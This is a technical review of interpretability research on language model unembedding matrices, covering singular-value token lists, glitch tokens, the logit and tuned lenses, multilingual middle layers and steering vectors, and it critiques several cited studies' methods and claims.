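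Miyashita sees a different design in each spectrum. Qwen's falls sharply after the first value and then stays nearly level, GPT-OSS's slopes gently, and Gemma's supposedly descends in steps, which would let an engineer control word choice through a few directions. The steps are hard to find in the published values. The supposed boundary between Gemma's first and second groups is a drop of 18%, from 74.5 to 61.4, but the first group itself contains a drop of 19%. The next boundary is a drop of 6%, smaller than two of the drops inside the second group. Miyashita also speculates that Google's training encouraged such a spectrum, but labels this as unverified. The values look like an ordinary decline that needs no such explanation.

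### From token patterns to word lists

Beren Millidge and Sid Black began naming singular vectors by their tokens in 2022. They decomposed the attention and MLP matrices inside GPT-2 models, multiplied each singular vector by the token embedding matrix, and read off the tokens with the highest scores. Many lists had an obvious theme, such as politics or ways of recording sound. As a control, they applied the method to random matrices and saw no themes. In the GPT-2 matrices, the first singular direction usually had very common words at one end and very rare ones at the other.

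The unembedding needs one step fewer, because its token patterns already have an entry for every token. Miyashita decomposes the matrix, takes the first 30 directions, sorts each token pattern and prints the 20 tokens with the highest entries. A selection of the results:

| Model | Direction | Singular value | Tokens near the top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1st | 21.76 | comma, "in", "and", "the", "a" |
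| GPT-OSS-120B | 8th | 6.36 | "INTERNAL", "SINGLE", "VALID", "RESULT" |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16th | 5.34 | "pizzas", "cups", "cafes", "tacos" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1st | 409.66 | "myſelf", "Monſieur", "itſelf" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3rd | 92.54 | "sauvages", "actuels", "complètes" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4th | 74.52 | "1", "v", "l", "2", "j" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 15th | 35.52 | "Ironically", "obviously", "needlessly" |

The letter ſ is the long s, a form of "s" that printers used before the nineteenth century. Further down, the list for one GPT-OSS direction contains only numbers, and several of Qwen's lists consist of characters from Hangul, the Korean script.

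The tokens in such a list have rows with large components in the same direction, so a step along it that raises the logit of one also raises the others. The tokens may share a meaning, but they may equally share a script, a spelling or a plural ending.

The list does not show that the model uses the direction. A direction's contribution to a logit also depends on the hidden state's component along it, and finding that component requires running the model. If the component is nearly always negative, the direction mostly suppresses the tokens on the list. Because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, the software may print the tokens at either end of it, and Miyashita prints only one end.

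Themes are also easy to invent. The tokens along the 27th direction of GPT-OSS include "auditor", "evangel", "imperson", "Avatar", "vamp" and "sabot". Miyashita suggests that this direction encodes authority, legitimacy and their subversion, but a mixture of unrelated tokens would look much the same. When Millidge and Black asked GPT-3 to label their lists, it produced themes for lists that had none, so they added a second prompt to check each label.

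### The Vocabulary Cluster Score

To put a number on how tightly a list hangs together, Miyashita defines the Vocabulary Cluster Score (VCS). It is the average cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of the top $k$ tokens, with $k = 20$:

$$\mathrm{VCS}(i) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{a<b} \frac{w_a^\top w_b}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_b\rVert}$$

A score of 1 would mean that all 20 rows point the same way. Over the first 30 directions, the scores average 0.39 in Gemma, 0.25 in Qwen and 0.14 in GPT-OSS. Gemma's long-s lists score highest, at almost 0.9, and Qwen's Hangul lists reach 0.66. (Some values differ between Miyashita's text and appendix: the first direction of GPT-OSS has 0.30 in one and 0.41 in the other.)

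Miyashita interprets a high score as a sign of stable output, because a small change to the hidden state along the direction would favour the same family of tokens each time. A low score would mean that small changes can favour unrelated words. Miyashita does not test either claim on a running model.

The score also lacks a baseline. If token rows pointed evenly in all directions, the top 20 tokens along a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would score below 0.01. Real rows are less evenly spread, and a component that all rows share raises every cosine without affecting any prediction. In the four-token example from the previous section, the rows of "cup" and "idea" are $(3, 0.5)$ and $(-3, -0.5)$, with a cosine of −1. Adding 10 to the second coordinate of every row leaves all probabilities unchanged but raises the cosine to 0.83. The difference between Gemma's average and GPT-OSS's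 could therefore reflect a larger shared component in Gemma. Scoring random directions of each matrix for comparison, or centring the rows first, would show how much of the difference remains.

### The average row

Miyashita's matrices are not centred, and this affects the first direction most. Write $m$ for the average row and $W_c$ for the matrix after subtracting $m$ from every row. For any direction $v$ of unit length,

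$$\lVert W_U v\rVert^2 = \lVert W_c v\rVert^2 + V\,(m^\top v)^2$$

The cross term is zero because the columns of $W_c$ sum to zero. The first term measures how widely the tokens spread along $v$, with every token counted equally, as Xu notes. The second measures how far the average row lies from zero. The average row shifts all logits equally, so it doesn't affect the probabilities, but the factor $V$ can make this term very large. In Gemma-2-2B, an average row of length 0.81 would be enough to produce the first singular value of 409.66, even if all tokens had identical rows. The length would be 0.35 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.05 for GPT-OSS-120B.

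Gemma probably has a large average row, since Land and Bartolo (2024) noticed in *Fishing for Magikarp* that the rows of the first-generation Gemma models are very similar to one another. We don't know how much of the 409.66 comes from the average row, but centring the matrix and decomposing it again would show this in minutes. LLaMA-2's single large value may also come partly from its average row, since Cancedda folds in the normalization weights but does not mention centring.

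The average row can't explain the order of the tokens along the first direction, though. Suppose three tokens have coordinates of 9, 10 and 11 along it. The singular value mostly reflects the shared 10, which doesn't affect the tokens' probabilities, but the differences of 1 and 2 still change the odds between them. The pattern of tokens along a direction can therefore be informative even when the average row inflates the singular value.

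### Token frequency along the first direction

That order seems to follow how common the tokens are. In a footnote, Cancedda states, without giving a correlation, that projecting LLaMA-2's unembedding rows onto the first singular vector shows it to be "highly representative of token frequency". GPT-OSS's first list, which includes commas and "the", fits this claim. Gemma's list of archaic spellings would also fit if it comes from the rare end of a similar ordering.

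Training gives a reason to expect this. Each prediction moves the correct token's row towards the current normalized state and moves every other row away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that row's token. If the normalized states have a common average component, the rows of frequent tokens build up along it, while the rows of tokens that are never correct drift the other way. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) reports a relation of this kind, in which the logarithm of a token's average output probability is roughly linear in its output row, along one direction that all tokens share and that involves few coordinates. The paper also reports that models pick up the token frequencies of their training text very early.

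*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) finds that the learned offset $\beta$ of the final LayerNorm encodes word frequency. The offset adds a constant to each token's logit, equal to the inner product of $\beta$ with the token's row of the unembedding matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, this constant has a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency in the training text. Fine-tuning the model on abstracts of machine-learning papers raised the correlation with word frequency in the abstracts from 0.38 to 0.62.

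They also removed the offset and averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 text sequences. Rare words gained probability and common words lost it. The KL divergence between the averaged prediction and the corpus word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2, but only to 0.17 in the largest. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss in nats, rose from 19.4 to 65.9 in the smallest model and from 11.4 to 12.1 in the largest. Larger models evidently depend less on the offset for word frequency.

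This supports the existence of a frequency direction without establishing that it is the first singular direction, since Kobayashi and colleagues do not decompose the matrix. Moreover, Llama, Qwen and other models with RMSNorm have no offset at all. In such models, the hidden state itself has to carry any general preference for common tokens. (Some last-layer neurons adjust this preference; they appear in the section on neurons.)

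A later test finds frequency at both ends of the spectrum. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, counted tokens in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and used the counts to construct the hidden state that should make a model predict every token at its overall frequency. With $\hat p$ for the frequencies, the state is

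$$\hat h = \sum_i \frac{a_i^\top \log \hat p}{\sigma_i}\, v_i$$

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing one singular direction at a time from $\hat h$ moved the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens most when the direction had one of the largest or smallest singular values. The logits of rare or randomly chosen tokens depended much less on these directions.

The bottom directions can produce this result even though $W_U$ hardly amplifies them, because the singular value cancels in this test. Constructing $\hat h$ divides by $\sigma_i$, the unembedding multiplies by it, and removing direction $i$ changes token $t$'s logit by $(a_i^\top \log \hat p)\,a_i[t]$ in absolute value. The test therefore measures whether a token pattern lines up with log frequency and has large entries for common tokens. A hundred tokens are less than 0.1% of a vocabulary of 128,000,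 so they can differ a good deal along a direction without giving it a large singular value.

No model produced the constructed state, so the test does not show how far real states extend along the bottom directions. At the top end, the result also depends on a constant. Adding the same number to every entry of $\log \hat p$ leaves the frequencies it represents unchanged, and Wu and colleagues drop this constant as irrelevant. That is correct for a centred matrix, but they do not mention centring. In an uncentred matrix, the first token pattern need not sum to zero, so the measured importance of the first direction depends on the choice of constant.

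The first direction is probably associated with token frequency, but other directions may be too. If so, a step towards the common end of the first direction raises the logits of "the" and the comma relative to those of rarer words in every context. The model's confidence rises if "the" was already the leading candidate and falls if a rare word was.

### Rarely trained tokens

Tokens that aren't common in any text can also produce a large singular value. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gets its vocabulary before the model is trained and often from different data, so some tokens hardly ever occur in the model's own training text. Land and Bartolo call these tokens under-trained. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". They are also called glitch tokens because they can make a model behave erratically.

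The rows of unused tokens end up close together. An unused token is never the correct next token, so training only pushes its row away from the current hidden state, and it pushes all such rows in similar ways. To find these tokens, Land and Bartolo average the output rows of tokens known to be unused, then rank the vocabulary by cosine distance from that average. For models with separate input and output matrices, they use the length of the input row instead. They then check the top 2% by prompting the model to repeat each token, and count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability above 1%.

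In OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data are public, the distance measures track how often a token occurs in training, from the unused tokens to the most common ones, as we would expect from the frequency direction. But the unused tokens seem to share more than a single direction. When Land and Bartolo removed the leading direction of variation from the rows of the first-generation Gemma 2B, the method still found 2,889 confirmed tokens, down from 3,161. Centring the rows instead raised the number to 3,310.

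Many of Gemma's under-trained tokens contain the long s. One example from Land and Bartolo is "müſſen", an old spelling of the German word for "must". They tested the first generation of Gemma and Miyashita tested the second, but both have vocabularies of 256,000 tokens, and these spellings are unlikely to have become common in between. The lists with the highest cluster scores in Miyashita's study therefore probably consist of words that Gemma almost never had to predict. The rows for these words would be similar because training did little to separate them, and a high score would then not be evidence of stable output.

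A large singular value is consistent with this, because singular values weight every token equally, regardless of how often it occurs in the training text, if at all. A group of 3,000 tokens whose rows are all displaced by one unit in the same direction produces a singular value of about 54. Gemma-2-2B's sixth singular value, which belongs to another long-s list, is 56.

Weight tying also makes the matrix harder to interpret. If the embedding and unembedding share weights, training also updates a token's row when the token appears in the input, so the row's position partly reflects how the model processes the token as input. Land and Bartolo list the first Gemma models as tied, and Gemma-3 is tied as well, so Gemma-2-2B probably is too. Miyashita does not discuss tying.

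### A score for glitch tokens

Miyashita proposes a detector of glitch tokens, the Weighted Projection Score:

$$\mathrm{WPS}(t) = \sum_i \sigma_i\,|a_i[t]|$$

Tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average become candidates. In GPT-OSS-120B, these include a Chinese token meaning roughly "plant encyclopedia", which users had already reported as a glitch token. It scores about 0.87, while the average is 9.95. Strings from Chinese gambling advertisements have similar scores.

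The detection is weak evidence for the method. The known token is one of 9,819 candidates, almost 5% of the vocabulary, and Miyashita neither prompts the model with the others nor compares them with published lists of glitch tokens. Gemma's lowest scores belong mostly to control characters and single letters. Land and Bartolo offer an explanation for such tokens. The first Gemma tokenizer has a token for every byte, and many of these duplicate ordinary characters, so they never appear in tokenized text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the candidates include "ForCanBeConvertedToF", a fragment of program code. Land and Bartolo, using a different method, show nearly the same token as an example from the earlier Qwen1.5 32B.

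The WPS probably depends little on the singular directions. It is the sum of the absolute values of $\sigma_i\,a_i[t]$, the coordinates of the token's row, so it lies between the row's length and $\sqrt{d}$ times that length. Ranking by row length would probably find most of the same tokens.

Combined with the average scores and their standard deviations, that upper limit implies that the first singular direction accounts for at most 43% of the total squared length of the rows in Gemma-2-2B, 21% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 6% in GPT-OSS-120B. The first direction is far larger than any other single direction, but most of each matrix's squared length lies outside it.

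### Inferences about training data

Miyashita concludes from the long-s lists that Google trained Gemma on a large volume of digitized historical documents. The under-trained tokens suggest nearly the opposite, that the tokenizer's training data included old books but the model's training data contained little of their text. Neither study counted these spellings in Gemma's training text. A token can enter a vocabulary even if very little data contains it. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that repeats a "Lorem ipsum" string to demonstrate long variable names in Java.

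The same problem affects Miyashita's most serious claim, that offensive words must have been over-represented in Qwen2.5-1.5B's pretraining data. Several of the model's lists contain words that Miyashita considers unfit to print, both before and after the post-training that turns the base model into an assistant. Miyashita bases the claim on the substantial singular values of the directions where these words appear. But Gemma's long-s tokens also appear along such directions, and they are probably under-represented. Miyashita didn't publish the lists, so readers can't check whether Qwen's words are common in text or leftovers of the tokenizer.

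Miyashita recommends the analysis as a standard safety audit before release. It takes little compute and can point a reviewer to suspicious tokens early. But every token on the lists is also in the vocabulary file, which a person could read in roughly half a day, according to an estimate Miyashita cites. An auditor has to run the model to find out whether it tends to write an offensive word.

Gemma's token lists are the same before and after post-training. In Qwen, the second direction changes from brackets to words in several languages, and Miyashita infers that post-training reassigned it. But the list could change without such a reassignment. Qwen's singular values after the first are the most closely spaced of the three models, with an average drop of 2.6% from one to the next, compared with 6.4% in Gemma, and a small change in the weights can mix directions with such similar values.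 A flipped sign would also change the list, because it would show the tokens at the opposite end of the same direction. Comparing the subspace that the first 20 directions span before and after post-training would avoid both problems.

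## Decoding intermediate layers: what the logit lens shows

The unembedding matrix limits which tokens can gain probability together, but which ones do in a given text depends on the hidden state. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist used the logit lens to follow that state through the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 as the model processed part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract.

The decoded predictions moved towards the final one over many layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early layers favoured "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", and later layers switched to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million" and later a comma, although the actual next word was "billion". In most places the final top prediction was already ranked near the top by the middle of the network, and the remaining layers mostly adjusted the order and the probabilities. But some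 predictions came late. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" reached the top only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from earlier in the text.

After a single layer, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, as measured by the KL divergence from the final prediction to each layer. Nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to decode to the input token and then change gradually. The jump after the first layer was far smaller when the divergence was measured from the input instead, as readers suggested. Input tokens also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, so they had not vanished from the state. The first "plasma" stayed unusually high, which may be how the model can copy a rare word later. But "G" and "PT" did not stay high in the other text,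 and nostalgebraist could not explain the difference.

### Why earlier layers can decode at all

Middle layers often produce states that the unembedding can decode, even though training doesn't require it. Nostalgebraist gives two reasons for this. First, layers only add to the hidden state, so its coordinates keep their meaning unless there is a reason for a layer to change them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favors many small updates over one large one. If an update of size $s$ needs weights in proportion to $s$, splitting it into $n$ equal steps cuts the total penalty from $s^2$ to $s^2/n$.

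Belrose and colleagues found evidence of such gradual refinement in Pythia-6.9B. At every layer, the update pointed against the gradient of the loss at least 95% of the time, so it tended to move the state towards a better prediction. The cosine similarity between the update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, but random vectors of the same dimension rarely reach 0.001. Deleting any single layer except the first hardly raised the loss. The first layer evidently does something different, which fits the sudden change that nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2.

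None of this guarantees that intermediate states are readable. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its hidden state at one layer, rotate it back later and produce the same output. In the three-token toy model, the final state $(7, 1)$ gives "cup" a probability of 55%. Suppose an earlier layer holds the same state rotated by 90 degrees, $(-1, 7)$. The logit lens then ranks "the" first at 57% and gives "cup" only 35%. The rotated state still contains all the information, and anyone who knew the rotation could undo it.

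### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a biased readout

The lens worked on GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Running the state through the model's last layer before decoding helped only partly. Even with this step, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

GPT-Neo's embeddings contain a large constant offset that may contribute to the problem. In the 125M version, the embedding rows have an average length of 11.4, and the mean of all rows alone has a length of 11. Two rows have an average cosine similarity of 0.93, which drops to 0.002 after one subtracts the mean. GPT-Neo's embeddings are tied, so write each row as $m + x_t$, with $m$ for the mean. Decoding the embedding of token $s$ directly, without normalization, gives token $t$ the logit

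$$(m + x_t)^\top (m + x_s) = \big(m^\top m + m^\top x_s\big) + m^\top x_t + x_t^\top x_s$$

The bracket is the same for every $t$, so it cancels in the softmax, but the term $m^\top x_t$ remains. This term raises the logits of the same tokens whatever the input, and because $m$ is so long, it can outweigh $x_t^\top x_s$, the term that identifies the input. Decoding an embedding almost always returns the input token in the small GPT-2, but in GPT-Neo-125M it returns the same token whatever the input. The offset is only a possible explanation for the middle layers, since earlier layers could remove it or add another.

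The lens fails in a different way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, it often ranks the input token first, and in BLOOM-560M it assigns that token a very high probability. The lens can therefore return an early version of the model's output, the input token or unrelated tokens, depending on the model and the layer.

Belrose and colleagues also found a bias that exists even where the lens gives plausible tokens. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts, did the same for the final layer, and took the KL divergence between the two averages:

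$$\mathrm{bias}(\ell) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average final prediction and $\bar q_\ell$ is the average lens prediction at layer $\ell$. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that one can't treat the sequence of lens predictions as a belief that the model updates on new evidence. A rational forecaster's revisions are unpredictable on average, but here one can predict which tokens the later layers will make more probable.

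### The tuned lens

If the updates that the logit lens leaves out have a non-zero average, the lens decodes a state that lacks this average, although the unembedding was trained on states that include it. As a first correction, Belrose and colleagues add a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ in place of the missing average.

A constant can't correct a change of coordinates, and the coordinates do drift. Hidden states often contain a few dimensions with very high variance, which appear at some layers and not at others. In Pythia-12B, layer 4 introduces two of them. After removing these two, Belrose and colleagues still found that the covariance of the hidden states changed smoothly with depth. They therefore also learn a $d \times d$ matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer:

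$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In the rotated toy model, $A_\ell$ would be the rotation back. Training leaves the language model unchanged and chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

where $p$ is the model's own final prediction. The true next token plays no part, so the lens has no incentive to learn anything about the text that the model itself doesn't use. Each lens starts as the plain logit lens, with $A_\ell$ the identity matrix, and trains for 250 steps on about 66 million tokens. For the largest GPT-2 it has about 2.6 million parameters per layer, against 80 million for a new unembedding.

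Across GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B it also had much less bias. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives accuracies for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens, counting how often the decoded favourite was the actual next token:

| Decoded state | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
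| layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The logit lens underestimates the early layers, but both lenses show progress that is slow at first and faster later. Individual prompts vary widely around this average. "Abraham" decodes to "Lincoln" from layer 0 on, and the last MLP slightly lowers the model's confidence in it. In a harder prompt about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at layer 11.

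Confidence is harder to decode than the top token. Normalization rescales an early state to the length of a final one, and in BLOOM the logit lens can assign very high probability to a token that the model doesn't end up predicting. The tuned lens avoids much of this problem because its training objective penalizes misplaced confidence. But the entropy of its output then measures how well an affine map can forecast the final prediction from that layer, which may differ from any uncertainty that the layer itself represents.

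### Testing whether the model uses the same directions

A trained readout can pick up features that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens by intervention. They defined the influence of a direction $v$ on the lens as the average KL divergence that results from erasing it:

$$I(v) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(h_{\setminus v})\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the lens, and $h_{\setminus v}$ is the state with its component along $v$ replaced by that component's average over the dataset. An optimizer finds the direction with the greatest influence, then the most influential one perpendicular to it, and so on. The search converged faster when it started from the singular vectors of the lens than when it started from random directions.

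They then erased the same directions in the model itself and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the output. Erasing directions that barely affected the lens, however, still changed the output by at least 0.002 bits.

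Belrose and colleagues also tested, on Pythia-160M, whether the lens and the output change in the same way. At a given layer, they replaced the components along the ten most influential directions with those from an unrelated text. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the output's log probabilities, weighted by the model's original prediction so that implausible tokens counted little. Agreement rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Both experiments support the claim that the lens relies on directions that later layers also use, but they don't show that later layers start from the decoded token and revise it.

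These models date from 2019 to 2023, and the largest has 20 billion parameters. Later work uses both lenses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still warns that the unembedding may decode middle layers incorrectly and that the logit lens provides correlational rather than causal evidence. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned one did not appear to matter much for two-label answers on 100 prompts, though this was an exploratory check with a single training run. The choice of lens may matter less for comparing two fixed tokens than for finding the top-ranked token among 50,000. A tuned lens also transfers to related models. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA-13B, and it worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA-13B, as a lens trained on Vicuna. However, a tuned lens depends on the text used to fit it.

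### Frequent tokens in the early layers

The choice of lens can also reverse a result. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the published tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens of the corpus, compared with about a third at the final layer. Around 80% of those early predictions changed by the final layer. When the first layer's top prediction was a token outside the thousand most common, the final layer's was almost always different.

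Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining: before attention has gathered much context, the best guess is a common word. With the plain logit lens, however, tokens outside the thousand most common dominate the same early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states, which is plausible given its record. But the tuned lens has its own reason to favour common tokens. Suppose a state contained no usable information at all. The best the lens could do is output one fixed distribution $q$, and the $q$ that minimizes the training objective is the model's average prediction $\bar p$, because

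$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathrm{constant} - \sum_t \bar p_t \log_2 q_t$$

Common tokens lead in $\bar p$. The learned offset $b_\ell$ could therefore supply the guess, with no guess in the hidden state.

Gupta and colleagues offer three arguments against such an artefact. The first is that the tuned lens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does, but its training objective pushes it towards that result. The second is that an artefact would appear at every layer, whereas common tokens dominate only early ones. This doesn't follow, because the lens would fall back on $\bar p$ only where the state contains little other information. The third and strongest argument comes from retraining the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the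 early layers. That makes a simple training bias less likely, but it tests only one token and doesn't separate the effect of the state from that of the offset. Decoding the average hidden state of each layer would show how much of the pattern comes from the constant part alone.

The tuned lens gives more detail on prompts with fixed answer options. In the published trace of one sentiment prompt for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, "neighborhood" leads at layer 6 and a line break leads from layer 7 to 14. "Neutral" appears among the top candidates at layer 18, and "positive" leads from layer 19 to at least 29. The model thus seems to represent the right kind of answer before the late layers select one of the options.

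An intervention supports this reading. In activation patching, an experimenter copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes. Gupta and colleagues copied the last position's state from a sentiment prompt into a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. In Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a late layer. The switch came near the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options on top. The match also held for GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B but not for Llama-3-8B, where "neutral", which was not an option, displaced a valid answer. The experiment tests when the model commits to a set of options, not the claim about common tokens.

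Tokens also differ in how many layers they need. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top ranks at about layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. The order stayed the same when Gupta and colleagues recorded the last time a token moved into the top ranks rather than the first time. This check matters because an early default to common words would produce some of this gap by luck. For correct three-token answers to factual questions in Pythia-6.9B, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens need fewer layers because the earlier ones make them easier to predict, as "New" does for "York".

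### Languages and scripts in the middle layers

When a multilingual model works in a language other than English, its middle layers often decode to English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) popularized this observation and described it as a latent English representation. Other models behave differently. Zhong and colleagues (2025), for instance, reported that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language.

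*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) follows the change layer by layer with the logit lens. For prompts that go from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words hold 1.2% of the probability at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. When the target is Russian, Cyrillic tokens stay at 5–10% through layer 23, then jump to 38% at layer 24 and reach 97% at layer 33. Patching, which is an intervention, mostly gives the same starting layers and so supports this timing. The paper interprets the middle stage as a default to English and the Latin script. But the prompts start from English, and English function words are among the most common tokens in most training data, so the effects of language and frequency are hard to separate. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines the more general question of whether an apparent lingua franca is an artifact of probing, and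 compares copying, fill-in and translation prompts.

A similar pattern appears for scripts. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to transliterate words, or write them in another script. When Llama-2-13B converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the output is pronounced "kaduva". Between layers 20 and 40, the lens shows the Latin pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before their Devanagari equivalents replace them. Gurgurov and colleagues measured the share of generation steps at which a romanized piece of the word was the top prediction with a probability above 0.1. They found such pieces in the last ten layers of all five Llama and Aya models they tested.

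They call this a sign of what one can decode, not direct causal evidence. The tokenizer may explain part of it, because Llama-3 splits Devanagari characters into bytes. A Devanagari syllable may therefore have no token of its own for the lens to display, while its Latin spelling does. Gurgurov and colleagues chose Llama-2-13B for the example because it has single tokens for these characters.

Their interventions concern the output script. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the outputs of five late attention heads with those from a Devanagari run switched the text from Latin to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts, provided the replacement continued at every step. Replacing the outputs of five random heads never switched the script. Switching from Devanagari to Latin worked on 77% of prompts. These heads help determine the script, but the experiment doesn't show whether the romanized pieces are a necessary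 step in producing the Devanagari word. Testing that would require removing the romanized form from the middle layers and checking whether the model can still write the word in Devanagari.

### Correct answers that don't reach the output

A model's middle layers sometimes decode to a better prediction than its final layer. In the 12-layer model in *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens ranked the actual next token first at some layer for 47% of positions, but at the final layer for only 39%. So at about 8% of positions, an earlier layer decoded to the correct token but the final layer did not. Some of these were probably lucky guesses of common words.

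Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt used the logit lens to study prompts that contain wrongly answered examples. They found that predictions decoded from early layers are often more accurate than the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, which the logit lens can't decode well. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer.

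*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes a similar claim about counting letters, with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". On 10,000 prompts, split equally among correct answers of 1, 2 and 3, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models scored close to the 33% expected by chance. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet linear classifiers trained on the hidden state at the end of the word recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, for words they had not seen in training. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell below 80%.

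The study then used the logit lens to find where the answer goes wrong. It tracked the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

through the layers for about 100 prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention widened the gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP accounted for nearly all of a 7.5-point increase. The study concludes that these late components suppress the correct count.

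The choice of prompts weakens this conclusion. The model answered all of them wrongly, so the gap had to be positive at the final layer. If the lens gives both numbers little probability in earlier layers, the gap will grow towards the end even if the correct count also gains probability. Plotting the two probabilities separately and repeating the measurement on prompts the model answered correctly would distinguish suppression from a preference for "1" that forms late.

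Activation patching partly supports the claim. The experimenters took pairs of prompts with different words or letters and copied activations from the original prompt into the altered one. Patching one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the model 10–15% further from the original prompt's correct answer, as expected if the head suppresses that answer. But they kept only pairs where the model favoured the correct count on the original prompt, whereas the lens measurements came only from wrong answers. So the two experiments don't show the same component suppressing the correct count on prompts where the model fails.

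## What a token readout misses and what it adds

A list of decoded tokens can omit information that the hidden state holds, or include tokens that come from the decoder instead of the state. Researchers have looked for both errors by comparing decoded tokens with the effects of steering, with trained classifiers and with decoders fitted on different text.

### Steering vectors and the logit lens

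A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task when an experimenter adds it to the hidden state. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built such vectors from the average hidden state at the last position of 15 prompts with worked examples, minus the average for 15 prompts without examples:

$$f_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{none}}\big], \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha f_\ell$$

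The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The 12 tasks included naming a country's capital, forming plurals and giving the first letter of a word. Nadaf tested them on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for a total of 72 combinations of task and model. For each combination, Nadaf compared steering accuracy with the share of unsteered prompts for which the logit lens had the answer's first token in its top ten at its best layer.

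Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens decodes the answer but steering fails. With 10% as the threshold for success, there were three such cases, against ten where steering worked and the lens failed. Both succeeded in 58 cases and both failed in one. In the base Llama model, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. (Nadaf also claims that steering matched or beat the lens on every task in every model, which the three opposite cases contradict.)

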